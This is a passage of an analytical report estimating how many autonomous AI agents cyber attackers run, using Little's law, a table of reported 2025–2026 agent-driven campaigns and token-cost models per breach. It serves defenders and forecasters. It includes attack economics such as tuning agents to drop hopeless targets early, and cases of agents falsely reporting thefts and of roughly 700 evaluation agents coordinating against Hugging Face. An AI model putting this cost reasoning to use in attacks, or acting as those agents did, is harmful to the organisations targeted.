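# How many autonomous AI agents cyber attackers could run over the next one to two years

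## What does "the number of attacking agents" mean?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person choosing each one. It picks an action, carries it out, reads the result and repeats until it reaches the goal or its budget runs out. An agent trying to break into a computer network does work that used to need a skilled hacker. One person can start many agents at once, so forecasting cybercrime through the end of 2028 requires some idea of how many agents attackers could keep running.

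The operator is the person or group that sets the targets and goals. An agent framework is a program that starts the operator's agents, gives them tools and passes results among them. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes frameworks in which each agent has its own task and all of them work towards a common objective. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often a word or a piece of one. Sellers price model use by the million tokens, so an agent that reads and writes a lot costs more than one that spends its time waiting for a slow server.

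### How much of the attack the AI runs

The word "agent" suggests more independence than most AI agents have. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale of autonomy that runs from "AI as a tool" at level 1 to "AI as an agent", meaning fully autonomous AI, at level 5. It also notes that most of the things people call AI agents are not fully autonomous.

Attacks can be AI-assisted, AI-run or fully autonomous. In an AI-assisted attack, a person runs the intrusion and asks a model for help with single tasks, such as drafting a message or summarising stolen files. In an AI-run attack, agents carry out and connect most of the steps, but a person still approves the important moves or steps in when an agent gets stuck. In a fully autonomous attack, a person sets the goal and agents do the rest without human involvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)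 describes an intrusion that was AI-run by these definitions, because AI did 80–90% of the work and people made the critical decisions.

It is harder to say when an AI-run attack counts as fully autonomous. In September 2026 Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 16 November it reported one, which its analysts believe was the first that AI ran from end to end, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Yet the same report describes attackers as still "approaching fully agentic intrusions", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* gives Google's forecast that sophisticated ones will arrive in three to six months. The most likely way to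 reconcile these statements is that the claim of a first attack covers finding and exploiting a flaw, while the forecast covers skilled intrusions carried through to the attacker's final objective.

Autonomy and skill are separate. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* uses the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" only for systems that could do what now takes roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. But a crude agent that tries a few known weaknesses on a poorly maintained website, and moves on by itself when they fail, is also fully autonomous and costs far less.

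Autonomy matters for counting agents because it determines how much of the operator's time each attempt takes. If a person has to spend ten minutes on every attempt, an eight-hour day allows 48 attempts, however many agents the framework could start. At one minute each, the limit is 480. So a campaign can grow a great deal while people still make some of the decisions. *Offense at Scale*, an essay by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, similarly argues that models can change the economics of an attack without handling all of it, provided they reliably speed up the steps that used to hold it up.

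### Ten, fifty or a thousand

In an invented campaign, the operator's framework defines ten agents, each with instructions for one type of business, such as hotels, dental practices or law firms. The framework starts ten attempts an hour for a hundred hours, where an attempt is one agent trying to break into one target. Each attempt lasts five hours. In total, the campaign makes 1,000 attempts, and 20 of them end in a break-in.

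A researcher who finds the framework's files will report ten agents. A hosting company that inspects the operator's servers on the third day will find fifty running. An investigator with the complete logs will count a thousand, because each attempt started a new copy of one of the ten. All three could write "the attackers used *n* agents" in good faith, though the largest figure would be a hundred times the smallest.

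The ten are agents defined in the framework. That number is almost no guide to scale, because a framework that defines three agents can run three thousand copies of them. The fifty are concurrent agents, meaning agents working at the same moment. An attacker needs enough computing power and money to sustain that number, and it is usually what people want to know when they ask how many agents an attacker could run.

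The thousand attempts are only meaningful over a period of time, and attempts per month is a convenient rate. This rate matters to defenders because each attempt targets someone. It can rise while the number of concurrent agents stays flat, because faster agents finish sooner and the framework starts new ones in their place. The twenty break-ins are the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, here 2%. Victims and the police mostly see break-ins, and twenty of them could equally come from 100 attempts at 20% or 10,000 at 0.2%. Estimating the number of agents from known victims therefore requires a success rate, and a good one is hard to find.

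### From attempts per hour to concurrent agents

Fifty and a thousand describe the same campaign, and a result from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, connects them. Little's law gives the average number of items in a system, L, as the rate at which items arrive, λ, times the average time each one spends inside, W:

L = λW

For a campaign this reads: concurrent attempts equal attempts started per hour times hours per attempt. Ten an hour times five hours is fifty.

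*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) proves the law by adding up the time every item spends in the system and calling the total A. For this campaign, A is 1,000 attempts times five hours, or 5,000 attempt-hours. If N attempts start in a period of T hours, the average number under way is A/T, the starting rate is N/T and the average duration is A/N. Multiplying the starting rate by the average duration cancels N and leaves A/T, the average number under way. This works because every minute an attempt runs counts toward both the number under way and the attempt's own duration.

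Little shows that the law is exact over any finite period and does not require a steady rate of arrivals or any particular order of service. It holds, for example, for an operator who starts 300 attempts on Monday and none on Tuesday. It can also be used to calculate the starting rate, so if logs show fifty concurrent attempts of five hours each, the operator started ten an hour. But the law is exact only for records of past activity. As Little puts it, "we are in the measurement business, not the forecasting business". Anyone who projects concurrent agents for 2028 still has to forecast a starting rate and a duration, and any errors in the two forecasts multiply.

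The average number of agents running at once depends on the period it covers. The invented campaign ran fifty agents at a time for about four days, a total of 5,000 agent-hours. Averaged over a 30-day month of 720 hours, the same total comes to about seven agents. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which period a figure covers.

The other mistake is to use the duration of a *typical* attempt, when Little's law needs the mean. Suppose ten attempts start each hour, of which eight fail after an hour and two find something promising and run for 21 hours. The mean duration is five hours (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21), so once the campaign is well under way, fifty attempts are running at any time, eight short and 42 long. Multiplying the typical duration of one hour by ten would give an estimate of only ten. Little's law also holds for each class separately, so it is often better to estimate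 the numbers of quick failures and long attempts separately and add them.

The calculation so far counts attempts, and several agents may work on one attempt. Little describes the same problem in supermarkets, where a shop that puts radio tags on its trolleys can count the trolleys but not the shoppers, because a family may share one. Using agent-hours per attempt instead of hours per attempt corrects this, one agent-hour being one agent working for one hour. If a coordinating agent works on an attempt for the full five hours and calls in four helpers for an hour each, the attempt uses nine agent-hours. At ten new attempts an hour, the campaign has 90 agents at work on average, spread over fifty attempts. Multiplying the fifty attempts by the five agents in each group would give 250, nearly three times too many, because the helpers are absent most of the time. Counting attempts can also overstate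 the number of agents. If one agent divides its five hours evenly among five targets, each attempt uses one agent-hour, and ten agents can keep fifty attempts open.

### Why numbers matter most for targets of opportunity

A chosen target is one the attacker specifically wants, such as a particular ministry or bank. A target of opportunity is any organisation that turns out to be weak enough to break into. A thousand attempts against one chosen target can produce at most one victim, and how much the later attempts help depends on whether they differ from the earlier ones. Against targets of opportunity, the number of break-ins grows in proportion to the number of attempts until attackers run out of new weak targets. At a 2% success rate, 1,000 attempts yield 20 break-ins and 10,000 yield 200.

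Attackers have always known this, but until now it has paid only for simple attacks. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) divides financially motivated attacks by how their costs grow. A scalable attack, such as spam or a self-spreading virus, costs very little more when the number of people hit doubles. The cost of a non-scalable attack is proportional to the number of victims, because each one takes some effort. Herley told a workshop audience that with scalable attacks "you attack everyone as often as possible" (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*). Non-scalable attackers can't afford to do that. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, concludes that they have to target people of above-average value, and that this value has to be visible from outside.

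Viable targets, those on whom an attack would work and be profitable, are hard to find. In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is viable, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then find an outward sign that is 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest (the required hit rate, 1/20, divided by the share of viable targets, 1/10,000). Signs that good are rare, so most viable targets go unharmed.

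Cheap agents change the first of those two numbers. Suppose an attempt costs a hundredth of what it did, so that one success in 2,000 is enough. The sign then has to be only five times as common among viable targets, so quite ordinary clues are enough. If one success in 10,000 is enough, the attacker no longer needs to choose targets at all. Agents lower the price per target, and the size of that reduction determines how many organisations are worth an attempt. They do not make tailored attacks scalable in Herley's strict sense, because every attempt still uses tokens and the total cost still grows with the number of targets.

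### Attacker scarcity

That price used to be mostly the cost of skilled people's time. Sophisticated intrusions need rare expertise, so the supply of experts limits how many targets can be seriously attacked at once, which Irregular calls "attacker scarcity". It gives the example of a software company with 50 employees, which is unlikely to face an expert, tailored intrusion even if its defences are poor, because the people capable of one have more valuable targets.

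Little's law gives a rough estimate of the limit. If each intrusion takes two weeks, ten hackers who can each follow two at a time can complete about forty a month. To do more, they must recruit, work faster or lower their standards. States face the same constraint. Just Security cites an analysis by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became markedly less sophisticated within weeks of the invasion, as the initial technical resources ran out and operators turned to cruder, more opportunistic methods.

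Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect agents to lift this limit. They argue that human attackers can manage only so many intrusions at once, whereas agents could pursue thousands of targets in parallel and tailor the attack to each, limited mainly by computing power. Irregular goes further and argues that the scarcity of expert attackers is already ending. Its evidence is mostly test results in which models complete steps that recently needed a specialist. These results are good evidence that expertise is becoming easier to obtain, but weaker evidence that 50-person firms already face expert attackers. Counts of attacks on such firms would be a better test. Even if expertise is no longer scarce, another shortage could still limit attackers.

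### Why a thousand agents are not a botnet

Cybercriminals can already attack many machines without adding hackers. They use worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and botnets, which are collections of hijacked computers that take orders from a controller. But every infected machine runs the same playbook, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues put it, so one software patch or shared detection signature can stop them all. Lohn (2026) writes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that attacks by worms and botnets on a single target typically all fail or all succeed.

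An agent can look at what a particular target is running and try another approach when one fails, so attackers who don't care which organisations they hit can compromise more of them. Suppose one organisation in a thousand has the flaw that a certain worm exploits, while one in fifty has some weakness that an agent could find. Agents would then get twenty times as many victims from the same list of addresses, and a patch for any single flaw would protect only some of them. For this reason, the number of agents is not comparable to the number of infected machines.

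It is unclear how much the agents' attempts really differ. Lohn assumes that agents are creative enough to act independently and works out what would follow. A thousand agents that run on the same model and framework with the same instructions will share many blind spots. The frameworks that Google saw attackers using in 2026 targeted simple flaws, and according to Infosecurity Magazine they leave "recognizable identifiers" behind. Google has published detection rules for one of them, ARTEX, and a rule that catches one copy should catch most of the others, whoever is running them.

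## How many agents have attackers been seen to run?

No investigator has published the number of agents a criminal had running at one moment. Investigators report targets, victims, tokens or the number of agents a framework defines, so the number running at once has to be estimated from these figures. For the campaign that allows the best estimate, it was probably in the tens.

### Up to the summer of 2026

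In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an attacker who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for nearly every step of a data-extortion scheme. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025) reports that the scheme hit at least 17 organisations. One person ran the operation, using the AI tool as an assistant that could also enter commands.

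Anthropic disclosed a more automated campaign that November. A group linked to China used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into what Anthropic called a "small number" of them. AI did 80–90% of the work in this campaign, which is the AI-run intrusion mentioned earlier. According to The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026), the human operators set objectives, reviewed the output and stepped in at key decisions. Anthropic could see this activity because the attackers were using its model. According to its statement, reproduced in Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025), it spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as researchers identified them. Anthropic did not say how many agents the attackers ran.

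Gambit Security, an Israeli firm, found a campaign in which one operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Researchers learned of it only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled, according to Express Computer's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*. The operator used Claude Code to break in and explore the networks, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data and suggest what to do next. Gadget's *AI hacking has crossed over* (2026) reports 5,317 AI-executed commands in 34 sessions. Over about seven weeks, that is one session every day and a half, so unless sessions lasted longer than a day and a half on average, the operator had less than one open at a time on average. The operator reached 400 million records, evidently without running many agents.

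Between May and August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike documented four more operators. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (2026), all four had left their agent frameworks in open directories, which are server folders that any visitor can browse. One operator, who used Spanish and English, targeted at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina with two agents. A "supervisor" picked the next step from a prepared plan and an "executor" carried it out. Mynavi News counts all 15 as break-ins, but the safer reading is that of KV.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, which counts them as targets and reports that medical records were stolen from at least one.

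The other three worked differently. An operator who probably spoke Chinese chose more than 20 targets around the world and broke into government bodies in two countries. The operator used Claude Code in two set-ups, one where it worked almost alone and one where it divided tasks among several specialised agents. A Russian-speaking group started a seven-stage workflow with a single command and stole corporate customers' data from an American software vendor. The least skilled of the four, in Indonesia, relied on 819 "skills" (packaged instructions for an agent) from public repositories, and still compromised several government domains and some private companies.

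CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to scaling such campaigns is the token budget rather than the difficulty of building the framework, because the two operators with simple frameworks still got into "numerous organizations" (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). This is a fair inference about engineering, but it doesn't show that tokens are the only constraint. KV.by mentions that the Indonesian operator occasionally had to prompt the model by hand to keep it going, and a person who has to do that can't manage hundreds of agents.

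### ARTEX

ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, the authorised hacking of a client's systems to find weaknesses. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 and withdrew it in October because criminals were using it, but copies still circulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) describes the early cases. CrowdStrike linked the tool to attacks on South Korean financial institutions from late September to early October, and attributed them with moderate confidence to a financially motivated Chinese speaker. Later in October, Microsoft linked it to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group that had compromised customers of the IT-management company ConnectWise.

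Investigators have published outcomes for these two campaigns but no count of attempts or agents. In an alert of 13 November, covered in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI reported that the Korean attacks exposed personal data on about 67,000 people and that the ConnectWise campaign gave attackers access to more than 2,250 downstream customers. The number of customers reveals almost nothing about the number of agents, because one break-in at a supplier can give access to all of its customers at once.

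The evidence on Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group, is more detailed. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks on multiple high-value targets using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and a second commercial model. Over 11 days from 17 October, a single ARTEX controller worked on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of them were compromised. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), that figure combines confirmed compromises with evidence of intrusion that CrowdStrike holds with moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in at only nine organisations. A human operator steered throughout, writing instructions in Chinese at decision points. The group also chose specific targets, such as foreign ministries and defence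 companies, so a success rate near 70% is weak evidence of what an agent would achieve against targets of opportunity.

By Little's law, the number of attempts under way at once is the rate at which they start times their average duration. Two hundred organisations in 264 hours is about 0.76 an hour. Nobody has published the average duration, and durations in other campaigns vary widely. Storm-0940 sometimes went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The security company Kaspersky studied a separate intrusion at educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which took three to four days from the agent's installation to control of the administrators' accounts, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A duration of three hours would mean about two attempts under way at once, and four days would mean about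 seventy.

Seventy attempts can be open while fewer than seventy agents are working, because an agent may be idle for much of an attempt. In Kaspersky's case, the agent spent about five hours mapping, did nothing for a few days, then worked for less than an hour more. Counting all the elapsed time as work would overstate the agent-hours more than tenfold.

The speed of commands doesn't show how many agents are running either. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a hacker at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, about as many as 38 hackers. A few fast agents could reach that rate. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Google's analysts recorded one ARTEX sequence that produced 27 events in 23 seconds, a pace of more than 4,000 an hour if it continued.

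The best view from the operator's side comes from Check Point, a security company whose researchers found ten ARTEX installations that exposed their entire databases. They could read the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) and Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) describe three campaigns from these databases:

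- From 14 to 29 October, two ARTEX consoles worked in parallel on ten services that sign unofficial iPhone apps. They used about 36 billion tokens, at an estimated cost of $700 to $1,500, and collected more than 300 signing certificates, of which three were usable. The operator mostly asked how things were going.
- In about five days, agents worked through 13 sites that trade accounts for Chinese mobile games and took more than 190,000 sets of credentials. Check Point's sample suggests that about 6,000 still worked.
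- In four days, agents pursued 292 objectives connected with cryptocurrency payments. They exchanged 400,791 messages, reported 230 security findings and earned the operator nothing.

IT-Online reports that the cryptocurrency operator gave no further prompts after setting the goals. Spider's Web adds that when the first attempts brought in no money, the operator let the system look for more victims by itself, so the operator made at least one later decision. Some agents also reported thefts that had not happened because they took a "success" reply from a server as proof, so counts of break-ins based on the agents' own records may be too high.

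The cryptocurrency campaign had 292 objectives but used 167.5 million tokens, or under 0.6 million per objective. The app-signing campaign used 3.6 billion tokens per target, about six thousand times as many. A long target list can mean many agents, or a few that spend little effort on each target.

### Forty-four agents and 19 organisations

In October 2026 TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security division, reported on three attackers whose servers were exposed. One used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework, mainly against Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes 44 agents that divided up the stages of the attack, from reconnaissance to the final report. At least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them Japanese, "were subjected to validation activity".

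The 44 agents seem to be those defined in the framework, each with its own job, and TrendAI does not say how many ran at once. The 19 are not confirmed victims. The wording suggests that agents checked whether weaknesses were real, but it is unclear how often they went further. By comparison, the operator in Argentina went after 15 organisations with two agents.

In TrendAI's other two cases, experienced people ran attacks with less automation. In one, a human led the attack for 24 days and used a language model for planning and tool-building. In the other, an operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026 and used AI only to write tools and scripts.

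### The Cairn campaign

The most informative case came from Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. Around 2 October 2026, he began scanning the web for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform on which AI agents work together on a problem. He found about two dozen in malicious use and could watch what the operators were doing. Reuters received his report before publication and also reviewed the most prolific operator's Cairn activity.

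That operator, a Chinese speaker, started on 25 September and sent agents against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By about 16 October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100, or roughly 8%. Successful intrusions typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost about $5,000, a little over $4 per attempt and about $50 per break-in, though TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that this is not a confirmed bill.

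The evidence for these break-ins is stronger than for most. Reuters contacted victims it had identified from the records. The farm-equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the attackers had reached a standalone product-support site. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating a report about a site that a supplier runs for it. Most of the others did not reply, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

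Fagerland said that the agents worked from start to finish without human intervention. If so, the campaign was fully autonomous in the sense used here, and it began more than seven weeks before Google announced what it believed to be the first such attack. But Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said after the Vapor Panda disclosure that there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human in the loop. The two may be using different thresholds for human involvement, since a person did choose the kind of site and could look in at any time.

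Converting these figures to concurrent attempts takes one line. Twenty-one days is 504 hours, so 1,200 attempts is 2.4 an hour, and at 23 hours each

L = (1,200 / 504) × 23 ≈ 55

attempts were under way on average.

This is probably too high, because Reuters gives the 23 hours for successful intrusions only. TechRadar applies it to every site, whether the agents broke in or moved on, but Reuters had Fagerland's report in hand and its narrower wording is the better guide. More than nine in ten attempts failed, so the time spent on failures largely determines the answer. Call that time *d* hours. A hundred successes at 23 hours and 1,100 failures at *d* hours give

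L ≈ 4.6 + 2.2*d*

If failed attempts lasted one hour, about seven attempts were under way at once. The number rises to about 16 if they lasted five hours and about 31 if they lasted twelve. It reaches 55 only if failures took as long as successes.

I expect agents to fairly quickly drop a site that has nothing promising on it. But a successful attempt stops when the agent gets in, while a failing one may run until the framework ends it, so if Cairn's agents were very persistent, failures could even have lasted longer than 23 hours.

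Spending offers a rough check. Check Point's app-signing operator paid $700 to $1,500 to work on ten targets for about 360 hours, or 19 to 42 cents per target per hour. The Cairn operator spent about $10 an hour in total, which would pay for 24 to 51 targets at once at the same rate. This assumes that the app-signing agents worked on all ten targets around the clock and that Cairn's agents used tokens at a similar rate, though campaigns can differ widely, as the cryptocurrency campaign shows. Still, the check makes a figure as low as seven look less likely, and fifteen to fifty seems reasonable.

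That range is for the number of attempts. Cairn's author calls it a "multi-agent architecture", but nobody has published how many agents worked on each site. With three per site, the range would be 45 to 150 agents. These figures are averages over three weeks, so the peak was probably higher.

### The cases side by side

The table gives the figures that the finders, or reporters who spoke to them, have published. "Not given" means that no figure is public.

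| Campaign | Found by | Targets tried | Break-ins | Agents | Operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, disclosed August 2025 | Anthropic | Not given | At least 17 | One coding agent; copies not given | One person, using AI at nearly every step |
| Chinese-linked espionage, disclosed November 2025 | Anthropic | About 30 | A "small number" | Not given | Set objectives, reviewed output, made key decisions |
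| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | Gambit Security | Not given | 9 agencies | Two AI tools, 34 sessions | One person running both tools |
| Argentine medical bodies, May to August 2026 | CrowdStrike | At least 15 | Between 1 and 15 or more; accounts differ | 2 defined | Wrote the attack plan |
| Probable Chinese speaker, May to August 2026 | CrowdStrike | More than 20 | Government bodies in 2 countries | Not given | Chose targets |
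| Indonesian operator, May to August 2026 | CrowdStrike | Not given | Several government domains, some companies | Not given; 819 skills | Prodded the model by hand |
| Russian-speaking group, May to August 2026 | CrowdStrike | Not given | A US software vendor and a government domain, among others | Not given | One command started seven stages |
| Cairn, from 25 September 2026 | NorForge | More than 1,200 | More than 100 | Not given; roughly 15–50 attempts at once | Under 100 characters of instructions |
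| South Korean finance, September to October 2026 | CrowdStrike | Not given | Data on about 67,000 people | Not given | Not given |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | Microsoft | Not given | Access to over 2,250 downstream customers | Not given | Not given |
| Vapor Panda, from 17 October 2026 | CrowdStrike | More than 200 | About 140 likely, 9 with confirmed later activity | Not given; one controller | Steered at decision points |
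| App-signing services, October 2026 | Check Point | 10 | Not given; over 300 certificates | Not given; two consoles | Asked about progress |
| Game-account traders, 2026 | Check Point | 13 | Not given; over 190,000 credential sets | Not given | Gave the opening instruction |
| Cryptocurrency payments, 2026 | Check Point | 292 objectives | Several databases; $0 earned | Not given | Set goals, later widened the search |
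| CyberStrikeAI in Japan, October 2026 | TrendAI | At least 19 | None confirmed | 44 defined | Not given |

Gambit has reported two more cases. In August 2026 it found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used an AI coding tool to break into seven organisations, and in September it documented a series of agent-driven attacks that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 credit card records. Reuters mentions both cases but does not give the number of targets or agents.

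The "targets tried" column covers different spans of time. The Cairn operator averaged about 57 new sites a day and Vapor Panda about 18 organisations a day, while the app-signing operator targeted the same ten services for two weeks. Of these, only the Cairn campaign is a clear example of a large-scale attack on targets of opportunity, because both its attempts and its break-ins are on record.

### Seven hundred agents against one company

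The largest count of attacking agents comes from an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, not from a criminal attack. In July 2026, agents in the evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack.

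By the definitions used here, that is one attempt by a group of 700 agents on one target. The 700 is also fairly close to the number running at once, since most of the agents using the board on the afternoon of 11 July were taking part. The counts are approximate, even with OpenAI's cooperation, because the records missed a small share of the activity.

The incident shows how many agents a leading developer can launch on its own computing power, and that hundreds of them can work on a single target. It is weak evidence about what criminals run, because OpenAI had no operator to hide and did not need to buy tokens from a supplier that might close its account. The investigators used about $400,000 of model access to study the records, which is 80 times Fagerland's estimate for the whole Cairn campaign.

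### The operators who got caught

In most of the criminal cases with a known operator, one person or a small group did what would once have taken a team, using a framework that anyone could download or a commercial coding agent. The operator supplied the goal and usually the targets. Beyond that, operators' involvement ranged from one short instruction to regular steering, and the campaigns with less involvement didn't clearly do better. Vapor Panda's steered agents got into far more valuable targets than the cryptocurrency agents, which ran with almost no human involvement and earned nothing.

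But these are mostly the operators who made mistakes. Fagerland found exposed Cairn panels, CrowdStrike found open directories, and TrendAI found open servers. Check Point could read ten ARTEX databases when 1,608 installations were publicly reachable, and it expects many more are behind firewalls. Metro Libre's *Un solo ciberdelincuente hackea 9 agencias gubernamentales* reports that, in a Check Point study earlier in 2026, every AI-run attack analysed surfaced through the attacker's own errors or an AI provider's monitoring, never through the victim's controls.

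It's hard to say which way this biases the numbers. Attackers who leave a control panel open to the internet may also run small, clumsy campaigns, in which case careful operators could have much larger ones that nobody has seen. But careful operators may instead prefer a few quiet agents to fifty noisy ones. Monitoring by providers has a different gap. Anthropic can notice misuse of Claude on its own service, but it can't see an attacker running an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on a private server.

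The Cairn figure of fifteen to fifty concurrent attempts is higher than a typical operator's, because Fagerland found about two dozen malicious installations and the press report describes roughly the busiest of those he could see. Multiplying it by the number of ARTEX or Cairn installations on the internet would give a large total with very little evidence to support it. Decoy systems, such as the Amazon ones that recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, depend less on an operator's carelessness, but they can count only the agents that contact them.

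## What does it cost to send an agent against a target?

Fagerland's $5,000 for the Cairn campaign is an estimate of the token bill. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, NorForge had no usage records, and its figure covers only the AI. Most published costs of AI-run attacks are also token bills, and a few multiplications are enough to explain them.

### From tokens to an attempt

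A model keeps no memory between steps. Each time an agent chooses an action, the framework sends the model the whole history of the attempt so far, including the results of every earlier action. Sellers charge one price for tokens that the model reads for the first time and a higher one for tokens that it writes. They charge much less for cached tokens, which are the parts of the history that their computers have already processed and kept in memory. The cost of an attempt is therefore

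c = F·p<sub>F</sub> + M·p<sub>M</sub> + W·p<sub>W</sub>

where F, M and W are the millions of tokens read fresh, reused from memory and written, and each p is the price per million.

Cached tokens soon outnumber the rest. Take an invented attempt that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and lasts 100 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and a software tool returns 1,500. The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 208,000 at the hundredth. In total it reads

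100 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 10.9 million tokens

In one attempt, the model reads 208,000 fresh tokens and 10.7 million cached ones, and writes 50,000. At hypothetical prices of $5 per million fresh tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $25 per million written tokens, the attempt costs $1.04 + $5.35 + $1.25, or $7.64. Without caching, it would cost about $56.

The cost of an attempt grows faster than the number of steps, because the framework sends the history at every step and that history keeps growing. An attempt of 200 steps would cost about $25, more than three times as much as one of 100. Many frameworks limit this growth by replacing old history with a summary.

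### From an attempt to a breach

If an operator makes N attempts at an average cost of c, and a share s of them succeed, total spending is Nc and the number of break-ins is Ns. Dividing one by the other gives

cost per breach = c / s

*ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) reports NorForge's estimates that the average task cost roughly $5, including failed and aborted ones, and that success rates averaged about 10% across the groups it studied. That works out to about $50 per successful task, which matches the estimate for the Cairn campaign. Both figures rest on NorForge's estimate of token use, so the match doesn't confirm either one.

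The cost per breach depends heavily on the success rate. If each attempt costs $5 and 1% succeed, a breach costs $500 on average. Luck also matters in small campaigns. An operator who makes ten attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 35% chance of getting no breaches (0.9^10).

Failures and successes can cost different amounts, and it is often worth separating them. If a success costs c<sub>s</sub> and a failure c<sub>f</sub>, then

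cost per breach = c<sub>s</sub> + c<sub>f</sub> × (1 − s) / s

At a 10% success rate, there are nine failures for every success. If a success costs $14 and a failure costs $4, the total cost per breach is again $50. Halving the cost of failures would save $18 per breach, compared with $7 for halving the cost of successes. An operator who doesn't care which sites are breached therefore gains most from agents that give up early on sites they have no chance of breaching.

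### Ten websites with a known flaw

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security company Wiz and Irregular, tested how cheaply agents can break into websites known to have a weakness. It used ten laboratory websites, each with one weakness modelled on a real incident, such as a hack of a bank or an airline. An agent succeeded if it broke in and retrieved a hidden string of text, called a flag. A professional tester first solved all ten challenges to make sure they were fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading models in the second half of 2025, solved nine of the ten, and all three failed on the same one.

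The result became known through Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026), which reports that agents completed the challenges for under $50, work for which human researchers would typically earn close to $100,000. Both figures probably describe the whole set of nine challenges. Wiz Research and Irregular's own figures, which include the cost of failed runs, are under $1 per success for six challenges and between $1 and $10 for the other three, or at most $36 for all nine. They also list the rewards that companies pay researchers for reporting such flaws, which add up to $92,300 for eight of the nine.

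In the three more expensive challenges, agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, at around $2 a run. By the formula above, that is $3.30 to $6.70 per success. Wiz Research and Irregular count these challenges as solved because an attacker can try again. With a 30% success rate, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

In a harder version of the experiment, the agents received only the domain that hosted all ten sites and had to decide where to look. They found fewer of the flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still between $1 and $10. Wiz Research and Irregular explain that the agents jumped from site to site and rarely followed a promising lead far enough, whereas the human tester narrowed the search as clues appeared.

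An agent did worse on a real incident, when Wiz gave it three leads and asked it to find how an intruder had got into a customer's system. The agent took about 500 actions over an hour on those leads without finding the answer. A human investigator who started with a broader search found it in about five minutes. One case can't establish a failure rate, but the agent failed in a similar way to agents in the harder version of the experiment, where the main problem was choosing what to work on.

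### Spending caps

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured how much an attacker should let an agent spend before stopping it, using Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions. They gave each model three attempts at every challenge, usually with a cap of $2.10 per attempt, and counted an attempt as failed if it went over. They then used the records of those attempts to count how many would have succeeded under a cap of $0.80.

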